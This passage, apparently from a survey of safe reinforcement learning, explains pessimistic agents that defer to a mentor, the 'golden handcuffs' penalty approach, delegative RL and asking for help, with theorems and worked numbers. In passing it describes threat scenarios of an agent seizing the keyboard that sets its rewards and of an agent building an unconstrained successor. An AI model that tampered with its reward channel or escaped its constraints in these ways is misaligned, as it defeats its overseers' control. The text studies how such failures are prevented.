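The zero condition would be useless if it held all the time. The operators prevent this by never giving a reward below a small positive minimum. Any model that predicts a reward of exactly zero then loses all its weight as soon as the prediction fails, and Cohen and Hutter prove that the zero condition holds only finitely often. In the forum post announcing the result, Cohen added that operators who gave rewards below the minimum would lose the performance guarantees but keep the safety guarantee.

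### The theorem

In this setting, an event is a set of histories that each end in an action. The event happens at the step when the agent's history, including the action just taken, belongs to the set. "Somebody pulls the red lever" is an event, and so is "somebody pulls the red lever during a thunderstorm".

Let $w$ be the prior weight of the true model. For an event $E$, let $c$ be the prior weight of a doomed copy of the true model, divided by $w$. The doomed copy is identical to the true model until $E$ happens and pays a reward of zero for ever afterwards. Cohen and Hutter prove that

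$$\Pr\big[\text{the agent's own action never causes } E \text{ for the first time}\big]\;\ge\;1-\frac{1-\beta}{c\,w}.$$

The probability covers the agent's whole lifetime. If the event ever happens, then with at least this probability the mentor chose the action that first caused it. The bound approaches 1 as $\beta$ approaches 1.

A sufficiently pessimistic agent probably also avoids every action that the mentor would never take, provided that a program on the agent's list can compute which actions these are. This follows because taking such an action is itself an event that the mentor never causes.

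### Why the doomed copy protects the agent

Suppose a machine has a red lever that nobody has ever pulled. The proof for this event goes as follows.

1. **The doomed copy is on the list.** A program that simulates the true model needs only one addition to simulate the copy, a check at every step for whether somebody has pulled the lever. Cohen and Hutter's list contains every model that runs within a given budget of time and memory, and the event must be easy enough to check within it. If a model may use time proportional to $t^2$ for its first $t$ steps, the check at step $t$ may take time proportional to $t$.
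2. **The data cannot rule it out.** Until somebody pulls the lever, the copy and the true model give every observation the same probability. Bayes' rule multiplies both weights by the same factor, so the copy always has $c$ times the weight of the truth.
3. **The weight of the truth rarely collapses.** When the true model generates the data, one divided by its weight behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler in a fair game multiplies the starting stake by $k$ with probability at most $1/k$. So the weight of the truth ever falls to $w/k$ with probability at most $1/k$.
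4. **The copy is in the ambiguity set.** The models in the set have a combined weight above $\beta$, so a model with a weight above $1-\beta$ cannot be outside it.
5. **Pulling the lever is worth nothing in the worst case.** In the copy, any policy that pulls the lever now has a return of 0. If some other policy has a positive worst-case return, the agent prefers it. If none does, the zero condition holds and the mentor chooses.

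Neither the agent nor its designer needs to know what the lever does, or that levers matter. The set includes worlds where disaster occurs because the prior gave them weight and the data could not remove it. A ball around observed frequencies, by contrast, may leave out every disaster that does not appear in the data.

The same argument covers many events at once. As long as the weight of the truth stays above $(1-\beta)/c$, the agent avoids every event whose doomed copy has a relative weight of at least $c$. A 1% chance of failure is therefore the total for all these events together.

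### How pessimistic the agent has to be

Suppose the true model has a prior weight of 0.1 and the doomed copy has a hundredth of that, 0.001. For 99% assurance that the copy stays in the set, $(1-\beta)/0.001$ must be at most 0.01, so $\beta$ must be at least 0.99999. The copy can then leave the set only if its weight falls to 0.00001 or below. This requires the true model's weight to fall at least a hundredfold, from 0.1 to 0.001 or below, which happens with probability at most 1%.

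With $\beta=0.99$ the bound is $1-10$, which guarantees nothing.

A common kind of prior would give smaller weights than these, because it halves a model's weight for every extra bit in the program that describes it. If the check for the event takes 20 extra bits, $c$ is about one in a million, and $1-\beta$ must be about one in a billion. The designer can raise $w$ by letting the mentor choose all the actions for a while and starting the agent with the resulting weights. If this brings $w$ to 0.9, the first example needs a $\beta$ of only 0.99991. This does not change $c$, because no data can separate the copy from the truth before the event happens.

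In practice nobody knows $w$ or $c$. For any event on which the checks are fast, the theorem guarantees that some level of pessimism is enough, but a designer who cannot describe the event cannot compute that level.

### What the agent achieves

Cohen and Hutter also prove that, with probability 1, the agent's return is at least as high as the mentor's in the long run. The comparison starts from the agent's current state, so it does not count earlier losses. If the machine has already broken, the agent only has to do as well as the mentor would with a broken machine.

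The theorem shows that the probability of asking the mentor falls to zero. In his summary of Cohen and Hutter's paper for the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah made the stronger claim that the agent asks only finitely many times. But an agent that asked with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ would satisfy the theorem and still ask about 14 times on average in its first million steps, with no limit on the eventual total.

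The agent can do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin at every step to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives 0.5. Whatever the value of $\beta$, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time. Here its pessimism does not stop it from exploiting a pattern it has seen many times.

It is less clear whether the agent could greatly outperform a human. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that a 99% pessimistic agent would act on any pattern it was 99% certain of, and that people often miss such patterns. But in the worked example a 99% pessimistic agent has no safety guarantee, and an agent with the guarantee would have to be far more certain of a pattern before acting on it. Cohen concedes in the forum post that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe might never become particularly superhuman. Shah made the same point by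 comparing the approach with impact measures, which penalise an agent for changing the world too much. He doubted that a method that uses no information about human values could rule out every catastrophe and still be useful enough to replace other techniques. He still thought it an underrated idea that avoiding drastic actions in new situations might be enough to prevent the worst outcomes.

Cohen and Hutter suggest that pessimism could also deter the agent from seizing control of its reward. Suppose an operator types in the agent's rewards. In one model, reward depends on the operator's satisfaction, and in another it depends on which keys somebody presses. Both fit the data. An agent that maximises its average return might seize the keyboard to test the second model. If both models are in the pessimistic agent's set, it assigns seizing the keyboard no more value than it has under the first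 model, in which the operator would be very dissatisfied. If the models' weights are 0.7 and 0.25, any $\beta$ of at least 0.7 puts both in the set, so this protection may need much less pessimism than the theorem does. Cohen and Hutter offer this argument as motivation and do not prove it.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem covers only the first time anyone pulls the lever. Once somebody has pulled it and a positive reward has followed, the doomed copy has a weight of zero. If a mentor pulls the lever by mistake at a moment when it happens to be harmless, the theorem no longer protects against pulling it later, when it is harmful. Another doomed copy, in which the second pull is fatal, still has weight, but less of it because its description is longer.

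The agent cannot tell which new events are harmful, so it avoids helpful ones, such as the first cure for a disease, just as firmly.

The arrival of step 1,000 is also an unprecedented event, and a very simple one. If a model in which rewards stop at step 1,000 has enough weight, the agent defers to the mentor when the step arrives, because every action completes the event. Just before that, only a few steps of reward remain in the agent's worst case, so it would prefer to run the machine hard, like the operator with no tomorrow, and would do so unless the random rule brought in the mentor. The theorem permits this because running the machine hard has precedents.

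An event has to end in an action, but a machine breaks by chance some time after the operator chooses how to run it. If the event is "an action follows a breakdown", the agent hands over to the mentor once the machine breaks, because any next action would complete the event. The theorem then holds even though the machine is already broken. A more useful event is "the agent takes an action that breaks the machine with probability at least 1%". Cohen notes that such events count too, but may be harder to compute than the breakdown itself and so fall outside the theorem. Running the machine hard at a hazard of 0.005 per step would not trigger this event, although it leads to a breakdown within 1,000 steps 99.3% of the time.

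Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm that plans far enough ahead to estimate the return to within a chosen error. With $\gamma=0.99$ and an error of 0.01, that is 459 steps. With two actions, two observations and two rewards, the algorithm works through $8^{459}$ possible futures, a number with 415 digits. It also chooses a new worst model at every future step, whereas the definition of the agent fixes one model for the whole future. Like the courier's rectangular planner, it can therefore be more cautious than the agent it approximates, though pulling the lever still has a worst-case value of zero. Cohen suggests replacing the minimum with an adversary that searches for a simple model that fits the past and gives the agent's plan a low return. He worries that practical approximations of this kind would lose the safety result.

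### A large penalty in place of the minimum

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get similar protection from an agent that averages over its models instead of taking the minimum. Real rewards still lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows rewards as low as $-L$, for a large $L$. An agent that has seen only good rewards expects more of them, so it has little to gain from trying something new and a lot to lose.

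If the agent's expected return falls to −1 or below, a mentor chooses the action. If the agent gives probability $p$ to a future in which every reward is $-L$, its expected return is at most $1-(L+1)p$, so it defers to the mentor whenever $p$ is at least $2/(L+1)$. With $L=999$, a 0.2% chance of permanent disaster is enough to make it defer.

The safety theorem is stronger than the one from 2020. Let $K$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises an event. If

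$$L\ge 2^{K+C}$$

for a certain constant $C$, the agent's own policy is never the first to cause the event. The result has no failure probability and does not depend on the prior weight of the true model. The 2020 proof follows the doomed copy of the true model only, whose weight may shrink. Ebtekar and Cohen use a prior in which every model still consistent with the data has a doomed partner. Together, the partners always have at least a fixed share of the total weight, however well or badly the true model is doing.

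The protection also weakens gradually as precedents accumulate. The agent's own policy can cause the $n$-th occurrence of the event only if $n\log_2^2(n+1)$ exceeds $L/2^{K+C}$. If $L$ is a thousand times the minimum, the mentors must have caused the event 36 times before the agent's policy can.

The agent also learns by following one of its mentors for a stretch at random times. At step $t$ a stretch begins with probability $t^{-1/3}$ and lasts $\ln t/(6(1-\gamma))$ steps. With $\gamma=0.99$, the agent has a 1% chance at step one million of starting a 230-step stretch, so it is still following a mentor about 70% of the time. That share falls to 26% by step one billion and about 4% by step one trillion. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent does about as well as its best mentor on all but roughly $T^{2/3}$ of the first $T$ steps. Cohen and Hutter give no such rate. Making the agent safer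 weakens this bound, because one of its terms grows with the cube of $L$. Covering events that take one more bit to describe doubles $L$ and multiplies that term by eight.

Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that nobody can compute this agent exactly either, and that it cannot achieve results that require doing something no mentor has done. A mentor may be unsafe when it takes over in a situation it would never have got into by itself. They also worry that the agent might build a successor without the same constraints, which a mentor might be powerless to stop. The theorem covers this case only if building such a successor has a short enough description and no mentor has done it before.

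### Dangers that the mentor cannot handle

A commenter on Cohen and Hutter's agent objected that such a conservative agent will not take extreme action even in extreme circumstances. If a flood is rising and only an untried lever can close the gates, the agent will not pull it. At best it will hand control to the mentor, which helps only if the mentor knows about the lever.

Vanessa Kosoy's essay *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL* addresses this problem with delegative reinforcement learning (DRL), in which an agent can pass any decision to an adviser. Kosoy's earlier essay, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, required the adviser to avoid every action that loses long-term value. When a catastrophe may strike at any moment, every delay loses some value, so the adviser would already have to know how to prevent it. Kosoy therefore divided the states into safe ones,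 dangerous ones in which a catastrophe is impending, and corrupt ones. The adviser must still avoid losses in safe states. In dangerous states it may make occasional mistakes, as long as it takes the best action with at least some minimum probability.

Her example amounts to a keypad. Typing the right code of $n$ binary digits ends the danger for good, and submitting a wrong one causes the catastrophe. While anybody is typing, the catastrophe happens with a probability of about $n^{-5}$ per step. The adviser types and deletes digits at random, so it takes about $2^n$ steps to find the right code, and the catastrophe almost certainly happens first. But the adviser recognises the right code when it sees it and submits it with some fixed probability, while it nearly always deletes digits from a wrong one. An agent with a finite list of candidate codes can type each in turn and let the adviser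 decide whether to submit it.

Kosoy proves that as the code's length $n$ grows, the agent's probability of catastrophe shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/4}$, up to a constant, while the adviser's approaches 1. The agent can thus prevent a disaster that its adviser could not have prevented alone. Cohen and Hutter's theorem does not guarantee this. Kosoy's bound shrinks slowly. If the constant is 1, the bound is 10% for a code of 10,000 digits and 1% for a code of 100 million. The best possible policy has a catastrophe probability of about $n^{-4}$. Like Cohen and Hutter's result, Kosoy's requires the true world to be on the agent's list.

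### Asking for help without a prior

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, do without world-models because Bayesian inference over them is rarely tractable. In each of $T$ rounds, their agent sees a situation described by $n$ numbers and either acts or asks a mentor what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the product of these probabilities is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in all $T$ rounds. The agent never observes the probabilities. It can rely only on what they call local generalisation, which means that using the mentor's action from a similar situation lowers the probability of avoiding catastrophe by at most a constant times the distance between the two situations.

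This is not enough by itself. Suppose the situation is a single random number between 0 and 1, there are two actions, and the local generalisation constant is 1. Suppose also that the interval is divided into 10,000 sections, and a coin toss decides which action is perfectly safe in each. Local generalisation allows the other action to cause a catastrophe with a probability of 1/40,000 on average. An agent that asks 1,000 times in a million rounds learns the safe action in at most a tenth of the sections. Elsewhere it guesses and is wrong half the time. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor never fails. Plaut and colleagues prove that any agent whose questions become rarer and rarer as $T$ grows is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

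Avoiding catastrophe is easier if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in ordinary online problems. An algorithm for this case keeps weights on candidate policies, asks the mentor in randomly chosen rounds, and lowers the weight of candidates that disagreed with the answer. Before following a candidate's action, it checks whether the mentor has already recommended that action in a similar enough situation. If not, it asks the mentor. The weights limit how often the agent errs, and the similarity check limits how dangerous each error can be.

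Up to constants and logarithms, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is then within $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ of the mentor's, and it asks about $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$ questions. Over a million rounds, if one number describes each situation, the gap is 0.01 and the agent asks in 10% of rounds. With ten numbers, the gap is 0.52 and the agent asks in 72% of rounds. The guarantee weakens quickly as situations become more complicated, unless some compact description of them captures what matters for safety. The agent only needs a way to judge which situations are similar, and doesn't have to know the description itself.

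Avoiding catastrophe is also the only goal in this model. Plaut and colleagues left open whether an agent that gets a single attempt at an MDP with irreversible actions can earn nearly the best reward while asking for help less and less often. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) builds on the same rule, in which the agent follows its original algorithm in familiar states (those close to earlier relevant questions) and asks for help in all others.

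### Caution learned from uncertain rewards

Uncertainty about a new situation does not by itself make an agent careful. Shah gives the example of a robot that encounters a lava tile for the first time and is uncertain about its reward. If the possible rewards average out to zero, a robot that maximises expected reward will walk across the tile, and only a risk-averse one will go round it.

Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) tested this combination of doubt and aversion to risk in *Learning to Be Cautious*. Their algorithm learns how uncertain it is about the reward function, with no information about what is unsafe in the task, and then computes a policy that is robust to that uncertainty. They ran it on a sequence of tasks in which the cautious behaviour becomes less and less obvious, and the resulting policies were cautious in every task. They designed the tasks for this purpose,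 so the results show that caution can be learned but do not bound the probability of a catastrophe elsewhere.
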